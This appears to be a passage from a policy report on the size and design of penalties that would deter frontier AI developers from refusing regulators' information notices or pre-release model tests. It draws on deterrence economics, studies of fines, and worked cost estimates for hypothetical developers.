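The differences are just as wide for a developer that has raised $5 billion from investors but has not started selling its model. It would owe nothing in California or New York, because the state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU could fine it up to €15 million, about a third of a percent of the money it had raised, once it had released the model there, even for free. The UK bill's fixed sums would allow a fine of up to £17 million, but only if the developer already supplied or ran a service the bill covered.

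## When a penalty deters: theory and evidence

If the developer of a general-purpose AI model withholds information that the law requires, the maximum penalty ranges from $1 million per violation in California to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the EU, but the size of a penalty does not by itself show whether a company will comply. It also matters how much the company gains by refusing and how likely it is to pay. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave this idea its modern form. Applied to an information notice, it means that a company that thinks only of money complies when

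*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *F* is the penalty and *p* is the probability that the company will have to pay it, so *p* × *F* is the expected penalty. *G* is everything the company gains by withholding the information, including avoiding the cost of gathering it and any fines or lost sales that disclosure would bring.

Suppose withholding a report would save a company £12 million, and the regulator threatens to fine it £30 million for openly refusing. The company estimates a 60 percent chance that the regulator will impose the fine, a 75 percent chance that the fine will survive an appeal, and an 80 percent chance that the regulator will then collect it. The product, *p*, is 0.36. The expected penalty is therefore £10.8 million, less than the £12 million saved, so the company gains by refusing. Only a fine above £33.3 million (£12 million divided by 0.36) would deter it. If the company lied instead,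 and the regulator had a 10 percent chance of noticing, the fine would have to be ten times as high, at £333 million.

Because the model multiplies *p* by *F*, doubling the fine offsets halving the chance of paying it. Becker saw that this could save public money, since investigators are expensive and a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the work that followed, including how to adjust a penalty when the state catches only some offenders. They had earlier concluded that the state should accept some under-deterrence, because catching more offenders costs money.

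In practice, a smaller, more certain fine may deter better than a huge but unlikely one. The law professor John Coffee pointed out in *No Soul to Damn* (1981) that the unlikely fine frightens cautious managers but not those who like taking risks. Managers also rarely know the odds of being fined, so their response depends heavily on how optimistic they are.

Economists often set the ideal fine at the harm an offence causes divided by *p*, rather than basing it on the offender's gain. A company whose gain exceeds the harm can then break the rule and pay the fine. That may be sensible for a factory that makes noise at night, but it makes little sense for an information notice, because the regulator often cannot estimate the harm until it has seen the information. Macrory's principle of removing the gain is a better guide here, although the gain is also hard to estimate.

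### One more day of delay

A company that is already late faces a new decision each morning. If *g* is what it gains from another day without answering, and *d* is the daily penalty, slow-walking pays as long as

*g* > *p* × *d*

Coffee mentions a case that gives an idea of *g*. Richardson-Merrell suppressed adverse findings about its drug MER/29, and by one estimate a two-year delay in withdrawing it brought in an extra $7 million, or about $9,600 a day. If the company had expected a 25 percent chance of paying, a daily penalty would have had to exceed about $38,000 to make the delay unprofitable. The $7 million was gross revenue, so the true gain, and the penalty needed to cancel it, would have been somewhat lower.

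A lump sum that the company already owes does not affect this comparison. Suppose it owes £500,000 for missing the deadline, and answering will cost another £2 million whether it answers today or later. Answering today costs £2.5 million in total, and answering tomorrow costs £2.5 million minus *g*. The £500,000 is in both totals, so it gives the company no reason to answer sooner, and neither would a lump sum of £500 million.

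There is an exception if the regulator has not yet fixed the lump sum. The CMA and Ofcom both consider how long a failure lasted when they set the amount, so each extra day may increase the fine. This works like an unannounced daily penalty, but it probably has less effect than a published rate because the company can only guess how much each day adds.

The daily comparison can also mislead if the gain arrives all at once. Suppose a company would gain £9 million by withholding a report from a regulator for 30 days, until it has sold one of its businesses. It gains nothing on the first 29 days, but it will still wait if £9 million is more than the expected penalty for the whole period. With a 50 percent chance of paying, the daily penalty would have to be above £600,000 to deter it. Once the sale is complete, the company has no further reason to wait, and a much smaller penalty would make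 it answer.

### What a late fine is worth

Companies usually gain from withholding information long before they pay a fine for it. If a company can earn a return of *r* a year on its money, a fine of *F* due in *t* years costs it only *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today.

*The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) reports that court proceedings over EU decisions against dominant companies between 1990 and 2014 took an average of 4.4 years in the General Court and another 2.4 years in the Court of Justice. If a company could keep its money for those 6.8 years, a £100 million fine would cost it the equivalent of £72 million today at a return of 5 percent, or £52 million at 10 percent. A fast-growing company that expects a higher return would discount the fine even more.

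Interest on the fine can cancel the benefit of paying late, though Coffee noted that a court collecting a fine in instalments would have to charge substantial interest. EU law also limits the benefit, because a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. A CMA consumer fine is more vulnerable to delay, because the company can wait until after an appeal to pay, apparently without interest.

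### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence against the simple model comes from a study of parents rather than companies. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4pm, but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

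| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after it ended. Detection was certain, so a low *p* cannot explain the increase. But the fine was small compared with the price of a babysitter, 15 to 20 shekels an hour, or a parking fine of 75 shekels.

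Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that the fine led parents to think 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. The contract did not say what would happen to a parent who was often late, so parents may have feared something more serious, such as losing their child's place. The other is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but once there was a charge, they could buy extra time without guilt. The data do not show which explanation is right.

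The information explanation probably applies to companies better than the one about guilt. It also fits Becker's model, because the fine lowered the penalty that parents expected. Before Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, a company thinking of ignoring an online safety notice knew only that the maximum was at least £18 million. Afterwards it could base its estimate on a much smaller figure. A regulator might therefore do better to wait for a case that justifies a large fine than to begin with a token one, although companies might then conclude that it will never act.

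The explanation based on guilt is harder to apply to companies, which do not feel any. But the lawyers and managers who answer a company's notices may well feel guilt, and they might become less careful if their employer came to treat fines as an ordinary expense. Unlike parents, companies also have advisers who read the statute and would know that a small first fine does not prevent a larger one later.

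A French town later had the opposite experience. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d’une sanction*). The charge was €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income, and the town could exclude the children of persistent offenders. Late arrivals fell by about 40 percent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

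This scheme is closer to the penalties that regulators use against large companies, because the charge grew with the delay and with the payer's means, and the town had a stronger measure in reserve, which it had never needed to use. But the town had also spent a year consulting parents and explained the fine as a matter of respect for staff, so the design of the charge may not explain all of the effect. The evidence is also weaker than in Haifa, because there was no comparison group and the figure for 2012 is extrapolated from the 11 centres with usable records. In those centres, the number of late arrivals fell much more clearly than the average length of the delay, which slightly weakens the case that a charge by the hour or day will shorten delays.

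Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and they did not claim that fines generally backfire. For companies, the experiment is mainly a warning about token penalties.

### Studies of corporate offending

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It compared new laws, punishment, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punishment alone had no significant effect. Regulatory policy alone had a significant effect at company level, but not consistently across types of study. Only combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

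An earlier review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), reported many of the effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figures below come from studies that compared companies at a single point in time.

| Measure | Number of results | Average correlation with less offending | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
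| Punishment alone | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Several measures together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The second result is statistically significant and the first is not, but the two estimates are very close and their intervals overlap almost completely, so they do not show that combinations work better than punishment. Both effects are also small, since a correlation of 0.114 would account for little more than 1 percent of the variation in offending.

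Most of the underlying studies could not separate the effect of a penalty from other differences between companies, and those with weaker methods tended to find more deterrence. Corporate crime is also a broad subject, ranging from price-fixing to pollution. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, used their own data on corporate crime to warn against pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject.

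So the reviews are poor evidence either that fines deter companies or that they cannot. Simpson and colleagues noted that offenders generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. If *p* and *F* were both low in most of the cases studied, Becker's model would predict little deterrence. The search for the 2014 review also ended in summer 2012, before the UK introduced most of its turnover-based penalties for ignoring notices.

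### Share prices and technology companies

Newer research on large companies mostly uses share prices. An event study compares how a company's shares moved around an announcement with how they would normally have moved, and treats the difference as investors' estimate of what the news will cost the company.

Ocepek applied this method to 18 cases in which the European Commission found that a listed company had abused a dominant position. The study compared surprise inspections, the Commission's decisions and the later court judgments. Only the Commission's decisions significantly reduced the companies' value. The fines had less effect than their size would suggest, and the effect was even weaker in the more recent cases. The sample excludes the Google cases, which were still before the courts.

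Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, studied enforcement against large technology companies in the US, the EU and China. Monetary penalties had a larger financial effect than any other measure. But in separate analyses of each system, only the Chinese measures clearly lowered returns. Chou and Wang attribute the lack of a significant effect in the US and the EU to long court reviews. That would fit the model, since a long review delays payment and gives the company a chance to avoid it.

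These share-price results do not prove that big technology companies disregard Western fines. If investors already expected a fine, the price will have fallen before the announcement and will hardly move on the day. A fall in the share price also does not mean that the company will behave differently afterwards. The method may be nearly useless for information notices so far, because the effect of a fine worth a few hours' revenue would probably be too small to distinguish from the normal daily movement of a large company's shares.

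### The deterrence trap

Raising *F* to make up for a low *p* works only up to the amount the company can pay. Coffee called this limit the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company with $10 million could gain $1 million from an offence and has an 8 percent chance of getting caught. The fine needed to deter it is $12.5 million, which it cannot pay. A person in the same position might still fear prison, but a company cannot be imprisoned.

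For information notices, the trap depends greatly on how the company fails to comply. A regulator always notices an open refusal, so *p* can be fairly high and the necessary fine may be affordable. But a false answer can go unnoticed. If a company gains £50 million from a lie that has a 2 percent chance of leading to a fine, the fine would have to exceed £2.5 billion to deter it. Few companies could pay that, and for most of those that could, it would be above the legal maximum. A statutory cap therefore creates the same trap as a lack of funds, but at a lower fine.

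Very large fines also hurt people who had no part in the offence, including shareholders, employees and customers. Coffee thought that judges would be reluctant to impose them for this reason, which would lower *p* as the law raised *F*. Coffee proposed an "equity fine", which a company would pay in new shares instead of cash. This could reach a young company with a high valuation and little cash. It would also spare the company's working capital, though existing shareholders would still bear the cost.

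### Shareholders pay, managers decide

Becker's model treats a company as a single person. In a large company, the people who decide whether to answer a notice honestly may lose very little if the company pays a fine, but may lose their jobs if an honest answer causes trouble. In Coffee's example, an offence carries a 40 percent risk of detection. The company would consider that risk too high, but a middle manager who faces a 50 percent chance of dismissal for missing a profit target may take it anyway.

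Coffee cites a case in which Ford engineers tampered with cars undergoing emissions tests and so gave the US Environmental Protection Agency false data. Ford paid $7 million in penalties. Coffee thought it unlikely that senior managers had approved the tampering, since the company could not have expected to hide it for long.

Staff may also hide bad news from head office. Coffee describes research showing that employees tend to be loyal to their immediate team and to filter what they report upwards. A company can then give a regulator a false answer that its senior managers believe. A heavier fine on the company will help only if it makes those managers check more carefully.

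Economists reply that a heavy enough fine should lead the company to monitor its staff and punish those who break the rules. Coffee doubted this would work when employees could hide an offence from the company too, or when the company could not pay a fine large enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in a theoretical paper that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at the company and even those aimed at the managers themselves. They also show that discounts for companies that report their own offences or run compliance programmes can increase harm by making the offence more profitable. This complicates the case for a large reduction when a company like OnlyFans corrects its own false answer, because the discount encourages companies to confess but also lowers the fine they can expect for carelessness.

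The problem of divided interests is probably smaller when a company openly refuses a notice. Senior executives and lawyers would normally make that decision, and executives who own a lot of shares would bear part of the fine themselves. The problem is greater when answers are incomplete or false, because a junior employee can cause that alone. Personal liability for a named manager, which the Online Safety Act and the DMCC Act both allow in some cases, seems better suited to those failures than a higher maximum fine for the company.

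### Reputation and compliance culture

A company may lose more from the publicity than from the fine. Customers may leave, investors may sell and other regulators may start asking questions. If *R* is that loss and *s* is its probability, the company complies when *p* × *F* + *s* × *R* exceeds *G*, so a modest fine could be enough.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that reputational damage can be a powerful deterrent for listed companies, and that it may account for some of the apparent effect of prosecution. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, however, concludes that companies respond less to legal threats than the conventional view predicts. On that view, executives should be easy to deter because they fear losing their status and income.

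Reputation is likely to matter most where customers care about what the company is hiding. A business that buys software to handle medical records would worry about a supplier that had lied to a regulator about security, but might not care about a late reply in a merger case. Some customers may admire a company for resisting a regulator they dislike, in which case *R* is negative and publicity makes refusal more attractive. Euro Car Parks' attempt to stay anonymous is weak evidence about the commercial cost of publicity, because the company gave personal safety as its reason.

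The other reply is that most companies do not make this calculation. They answer notices because the law requires it and because their lawyers would be alarmed if they did not. At the French after-school centres, parents were late for only about 0.6 percent of collections even before the town introduced a fine, which shows how much a norm can achieve without one. The other companies that received notices like Euro Car Parks' also complied, before the CMA had ever used its new power to fine.

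Deschamps and Pénin point out that such a norm is fragile because people follow it partly because they believe others do. If companies see a rival ignore a notice and go unpunished, some may stop treating compliance as automatic. A penalty can therefore be useful even if it hardly affects the companies that would have complied anyway. But a company's habit of answering routine requests is weak evidence of how it would respond to one that threatens its most valuable product. Its directors would almost certainly discuss such a request, and they might well ask how large the fine would be.

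## A penalty that would deter a frontier AI developer

A developer's directors would compare the fine with what the company could gain by refusing. Suppose UK law let a regulator demand 30 days of access to a new model before its release. No regulator has this power, but a 30-day period is realistic. KEYT reports that a US executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review 30 days before release.

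A developer that refused to comply with an information notice could release its model sooner, keep its methods secret and avoid a damaging finding. No company publishes figures for these gains, so the estimates below depend heavily on assumptions, some of which are little more than guesses.

### Three companies

The laboratory has annual revenue of $50 billion, similar to OpenAI's (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), and an assumed valuation of $1 trillion. Anthropic, which has more revenue, began public trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026) and closed the day at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

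The group has annual revenue of $400 billion, about the same as Google's parent company, Alphabet. We assume its AI business has the same revenue and value as the laboratory.

The start-up resembles Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) describes SSI as having no product or revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026.

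### Releasing on time

A 30-day test costs a developer sales only if it delays the release. If outside testers could work while the developer finished its own checks, there might be no delay. For now, the delay is assumed to be the full 30 days.

The evidence on what a month's delay would cost is mixed. OpenAI released new flagship models on 17 November 2026, but Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that they did not immediately increase revenue. A billing mistake that undercounted most users' usage may have hidden some of the demand.

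AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes OpenAI's revenue shortfall, almost a fifth of its forecast for the quarter, mainly to the weak debut. If a better model had closed that gap, it would have added about $12 billion a year, or roughly 25% of OpenAI's revenue. This estimate is probably too high, because the quarter was already half over when the models came out.

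A US government order took Anthropic's flagship model, Fable 5, off sale for 19 days in June 2026. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), FutureSearch kept its median forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, partly because the company's other models were still on sale. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters.

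If a new model immediately added 10 percent to the laboratory's revenue, and half of the extra money was left after computing costs, a 30-day delay would cost the laboratory $411 million in revenue and $205 million in profit. The cost would be higher if customers moved permanently to a rival, and lower if they waited for the new model.

The start-up has no sales to lose, but a delay postpones everything it hopes to earn. If its investors expect a return of 10 percent a year on $32 billion, a 30-day delay costs them about $263 million.

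### Secrecy and adverse findings

The value of secrecy depends on what the testers can see. Testers who can only type questions into a model learn little about how the developer built it, but testers with a copy of the model or its source code could leak something valuable. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that would cost the laboratory 5 percent of its value, the expected loss would be $50 million. If the same leak would destroy half the value of the start-up, which consists almost entirely of unpublished research, the start-up's expected loss would be $16 million.

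An adverse finding could cost much more. The US government issued its order against Fable 5 three days after the model's release. Officials had learned of a way to bypass its safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Fortune (2026). Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* reports that a financial contract linked to Anthropic's pre-listing value fell by 3.7 percent. Anthropic was then valued at $965 billion, so a fall of that size in its valuation would be about $36 billion.

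One speculative contract is a crude measure, and part of the fall may have reflected surprise that the government would act at all. FutureSearch did not lower its median valuation of Anthropic, though it cut the low end of its range from $750 billion to $627 billion. It reversed most of that cut after the government lifted the order.

A 3.7 percent fall in the laboratory's value would be $37 billion. If there is a 5 percent chance that the test would find a weakness this serious, and a 50 percent chance that nobody else would have found it soon after release, refusing the test saves the laboratory an expected $925 million. The start-up would have only one product, so its assumed loss from a serious finding is larger, at 20 percent of its value. Refusing saves it an expected $160 million.

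| Expected gain from refusing a 30-day test | Laboratory | Group | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing on time | $205 million | $205 million | $263 million |
| Secrecy | $50 million | $50 million | $16 million |
| Avoiding an adverse finding | $925 million | $925 million | $160 million |
| Total | $1.18 billion | $1.18 billion | $439 million |
| Fine needed if the chance of paying is 50 percent | $2.36 billion | $2.36 billion | $878 million |

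The developer's gain depends mostly on the chance of a serious finding. If that chance is 1 percent, the gain falls to $440 million. If the developer already suspects a serious problem and puts the chance at 50 percent, the gain is $9.5 billion, and a fine would have to exceed $19 billion to deter it. Fines are therefore least likely to deter a developer that has good reason to think its model is dangerous.

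A test can also save a developer money. Anthropic had to add a new safety filter before Fable 5 could return. If an outside tester had found the weakness before the release, Anthropic might have avoided going 19 days without its best product. A developer that expected a test to help in this way would have a financial reason to accept it.

### What each penalty would cost

The next table gives the maximum penalty after 7, 30 and 90 days of refusal, based on current revenue and the assumption that the daily penalty starts on the first day.

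| Penalty | Days of refusal | Laboratory | Group | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 lump sum | 7, 30 or 90 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 percent of annual turnover | 7, 30 or 90 | $500 million | $4 billion | 0 |
| 10 percent of annual turnover | 7, 30 or 90 | $5 billion | $40 billion | 0 |
| 10 percent or £18 million, whichever is higher | 7, 30 or 90 | $5 billion | $40 billion | $24 million |
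| 5 percent of daily turnover | 7 | $48 million | $384 million | 0 |
| 5 percent of daily turnover | 30 | $205 million | $1.6 billion | 0 |
| 5 percent of daily turnover | 90 | $616 million | $4.9 billion | 0 |

A fine of £30,000 would not affect any of these decisions. For the laboratory, even a 1 percent fine that it was certain to pay would be less than half of the estimated gain. The 10 percent maximum is high enough, but the regulator would have to impose a fine of nearly half that maximum. The largest companies fined so far for withholding or misstating information paid at most about 0.4 percent of their revenue.

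The daily penalty would take 172 days to match the laboratory's gain if the laboratory was certain to pay, and 345 days if it had a 50% chance of avoiding the penalty. A 60-day limit like Ofcom's would stop the penalty from accruing long before either point.

A daily penalty set as a share of turnover has another limit, whatever the company's size. Each day of earlier release earns the company a day's extra profit from the new model. If that profit is more than 5 percent of the company's daily revenue, it covers the whole penalty, even if the company is certain to be caught. In the estimate above it is exactly 5 percent, so the daily penalty would cancel the gain from early release but would not offset any gain from secrecy or from avoiding adverse findings.

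The group has the same gain as the laboratory but faces penalties eight times as large. A fine of 1 percent of turnover would cost it $4 billion. With an even chance of paying, its expected penalty would be $2 billion, so refusal would not be worthwhile. The fine would deter the group only if the law counts the whole group's turnover. If the law counted only the AI subsidiary's $50 billion, the maximum fine would fall to $500 million. A group could reduce even that by having the subsidiary supply its models to sister companies at a low internal price.

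The percentages produce no penalty for the start-up, and the £18 million minimum is only about 5 percent of its estimated gain. Raising the minimum to $878 million would let a regulator threaten a small business with an absurd sum. A better rule might set the maximum at a percentage of turnover or of the money a company has raised from investors, whichever is higher. At 10 percent of $7 billion, the start-up's maximum would be $700 million, which is a little low if the chance of paying is only 50 percent but is in the right range. The start-up's valuation would be a less reliable basis because it depends on the opinion of a few investors and can collapse.

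Turnover is also a poor measure for a company that has plenty of sales but is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, according to Sacra. By the end of October 2026, its annualised revenue was $81 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports from a regulatory filing. If a UK regulator fined Anthropic in December 2026, a 1 percent maximum would be $46 million based on its last full year's revenue, but $810 million based on its annualised October revenue. Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four would remove most of this difference. For Anthropic's third quarter, that gives $68 billion and a maximum of $680 million.

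### Starting the clock and raising the rate

The CMA took 46 days to send Euro Car Parks a provisional notice. That would be too slow against a frontier AI developer, because a developer that wanted to save 30 days would already have released its model.

The regulator could instead state the daily rate in the original notice and begin charging the day after the deadline, much as the European Commission did with Qualcomm. It could cancel the charge for any days on which the company had not received the notice or had a reasonable excuse. If the company challenged the notice in court, the penalty could keep growing at a lower rate, and the company would owe nothing if it won. Hopeless challenges would then be expensive, but companies with a real case could still go to court.

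The rate could also rise over time. If it was 5 percent of daily turnover for the first 30 days, 10 percent for the next 30 and 20 percent for the 30 after that, the laboratory would owe $1.4 billion after 90 days, compared with $616 million at a flat 5 percent. A company that was a few days late through carelessness would pay no more than under the flat rate.

But a rate that rises slowly suits an unanswered letter better than a refused model test, because the developer gains most from refusing a test in the weeks before release. Linking the increase to the release might work better. The rate could be 5 percent while the developer held the model back, and 20 percent once it released the model without allowing the test. At the higher rate, the laboratory would owe $27 million a day and lose its estimated gain in 43 days. It would also have a reason to postpone the release while it argued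 with the regulator.

### Taking back the gain

Macrory wanted sanctions to remove any financial gain from non-compliance. If a developer released a model without the required test, a regulator could remove at least part of that gain by claiming the model's UK revenue until the developer allowed the test. If the laboratory earned 5 percent of its revenue in the UK and half of that came from the new model, the claim would be about $3.4 million a day.

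The regulator could calculate this sum from ordinary sales records, whereas it would have to guess the value of avoiding a bad finding. The sum is also easy to defend in court, since the company would only be giving up money it should not yet have earned. On its own, however, it is too small to deter the company, and a developer that gave its model away would owe nothing.

A power to reopen the penalty would remove some of the remaining gain from non-compliance. Suppose the laboratory refused a test and paid a moderate fine, and a serious weakness came to light two years later. If the regulator could then fine it again for the original refusal, the laboratory would have less to gain from hiding the weakness in the first place. The same power would help with false answers, which regulators often discover late. A time limit of perhaps five years would keep the threat of a further fine from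 lasting indefinitely.

### Deliberate refusal and partial compliance

The law could set two maximums, because 10 percent is hard to justify for a missed email and 1 percent is too low for a calculated refusal. Intent is difficult to prove, since the evidence is usually in the company's own files. The regulator could address this by sending a second notice to a named executive, stating that the higher maximum will apply if the company still refuses. A company that ignored that notice could hardly claim to have made a mistake. The CMA relied on similar reasoning against Facebook in the Giphy case.

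A developer could also allow a test but make it nearly worthless. It might supply an older version of the model, limit the number of questions so tightly that the testers couldn't finish, or leave its staff unavailable to fix technical problems. Each of these looks like cooperation. To prevent this, the regulator could publish in advance what full compliance requires:

- access to the version that the developer intends to release, and to a copy without its safety filters
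- 30 days of working access, with enough capacity to complete the planned tests
- a technical contact who replies within one working day
- prompt notice of any later change that could affect the results

Supplying the wrong version should count as supplying nothing, because the results would describe a different product. If the developer failed on the other points, part of the daily penalty could keep running, set by published percentages so that the developer would know what each shortcut would cost.

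Publication also matters to developers that want to comply. In August 2026, the Trump administration told technology companies that it would not release its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. A penalty for failing to meet unpublished standards would be much harder to defend than a voluntary scheme whose standards are unpublished.

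### Managers and courts

Fines on named managers might worry a salaried compliance officer, but not a wealthy founder. Suppose an executive owns 1 percent of a laboratory worth $1 trillion. If an adverse finding cut the laboratory's value by 3.7 percent, the executive's stake would lose $370 million in value. A month of the CMA's maximum daily penalties on a manager would total about $600,000.

The Online Safety Act's threat to prosecute managers is more promising because a company cannot serve a manager's prison sentence. But a developer could name a compliance officer in London who had no say over the model's release. An AI law would have to require the developer to name a manager with authority over that decision. If that person lived in California, prosecution would probably depend on extradition, which is slow and uncertain.

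SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that Baronesses Kidron and Ludford recently backed amendments to make senior executives liable in civil law, citing similar rules in finance and in EU cyber security law. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the bill already allowed substantial fines on companies and that later regulations would require board-level governance. Her reply is weaker for a start-up with no turnover, whose managers might notice only a personal penalty.

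Contempt of court would work against all three companies. The regulator would first ask the High Court to order the developer to allow the test. If the developer disobeyed, the court could impose a fine with no statutory limit, seize assets or imprison a responsible director for up to two years. The court could base the fine on the start-up's cash instead of its turnover. The court would need proof to the criminal standard that the company had broken a clear order, so the published criteria would help here too.

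Contempt proceedings are slow. A court might take weeks to order the company to comply and longer to punish a breach, and by then the model could be on sale. Contempt is therefore better as a last resort than as the main threat. It would also be of little use against a company with no people or property in the UK.

### No test, no release

The law could instead bar a developer from releasing a model in the UK until the regulator has tested it. As in a merger case, the company would not gain time by refusing. The rule would apply equally to a company with no revenue, and the regulator would not have to collect any money from a developer that obeyed it.

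Recent US cases suggest that government control over model releases works quickly. Anthropic received the order against Fable 5 at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026 and disabled the model worldwide to comply. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, initially to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. No UK regulator has obtained an answer nearly as quickly by threatening a fine.

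But the UK has less leverage. If the laboratory earned 5 percent of its revenue there, withholding a new model from UK customers for 30 days would cost it only about $10 million in profit. The pressure on the laboratory would grow as its older models fell behind. Losing the UK market entirely would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue a year, or $1.25 billion in profit at a 50 percent profit margin.

A regulator with too few testers could also delay honest developers, so the law should let a developer release its model if the regulator has not finished testing within 30 days of getting full access. A release condition would not cover models used only inside the company or detect false answers, and blocking a model's UK release would achieve little if anyone could download it from abroad. Fines and personal liability would still be necessary in these three cases.

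### Companies might leave the UK

The estimates above give some support to the objection that developers would withhold their models from Britain. If each test cost the laboratory an expected $1.18 billion and it released three models a year, tests would cost it about $3.5 billion a year, nearly three times its assumed UK profit. A company that cared only about money would stop selling in the UK, and a larger fine would not persuade it to stay.

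The better response is to make compliance cheaper. If the testers worked alongside the developer's own staff, testing need not delay the release. If they worked on the developer's premises, the risk of a leak might fall by 90 percent. The expected cost of an adverse finding might fall by the same proportion if the regulator told the developer about a weakness privately and gave it time to fix the problem. Compliance would then cost about $100 million a test, or $300 million a year, well below the profit from staying. A 1 percent fine would be enough to deter refusal, even if there were only an even chance that the developer would have to pay it.

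Developers' past behaviour supports the lower figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI access to models even though they faced no penalty for refusing. They must have thought that the benefits, including the government's goodwill, outweighed the drawbacks. This doesn't show that they would accept a test by a regulator with the power to block their product.

The most detailed evidence on withheld models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the UK or the EU.

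Given that record, developers seem unlikely to leave the UK en masse, but this does not fully answer the objection. The study suggests that the EU had more delays than the UK because it enforced similar data protection rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify them. Heavy fines combined with vague duties could therefore lead developers to withhold some models from the UK.

Losing access would harm Britain. Smith points out that no British developer makes general-purpose models, and that someone recently used OpenAI's tools to find a security flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. British companies would be worse off if attackers had such tools and they did not. This is a good reason to keep the test short and the criteria clear, but a weaker reason to have no penalty, because a developer could then withhold evidence of a dangerous flaw without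 losing any British sales.

### Large fines might be disproportionate

A fine of $2.36 billion for refusing a test would look extraordinary compared with the £473,000 that Euro Car Parks paid or the £50 million that Facebook paid. The test might also find nothing wrong, in which case, on this view, the company would have paid billions for a procedural breach that harmed nobody.

When a company refuses a test, nobody can know whether there was harm, so a court cannot sensibly insist on proof of it. The court can still ask whether the regulator needed the test, gave fair warning and tried a smaller penalty first. A large penalty is easier to defend if it builds up daily, because the total becomes enormous only if the company keeps refusing. If the regulator also made compliance cheap, it usually would not need a fine of billions.

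Regulators would still need the confidence to threaten large sums. Griffiths told the Lords committee that he did not think Ofcom would be "swayed by the figure of $18 billion" when deciding how much to fine a company, because the Online Safety Act sets the limit. Ofcom has not yet had to act on that view, and a developer's lawyers would probably discount it until Ofcom had fined a very large company under the Act and won the appeal.

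### Washington might retaliate

Most frontier developers are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A multi-billion-dollar fine on one of those companies could provoke a response that cost Britain far more than the fine brought in. The risk is greatest when the developer withholds information because its own government has asked it to.

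No UK penalty is likely to make a developer disobey a US order. The US government can disable a developer's best product within hours. It also seems to decide who gets access to the most restricted models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of approved partners now need government approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary.

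It would therefore be sensible to accept a binding US order as an excuse and let the two governments settle the matter. The CMA's policy leaves open whether such an order would count. An informal request should not count, because a developer could ask friendly officials for one whenever a test was inconvenient. A partial solution would be to suspend the daily penalty for a short fixed period while the governments talked. This could perhaps be 30 days, which would have covered the 17-day dispute over AISI's access in September.

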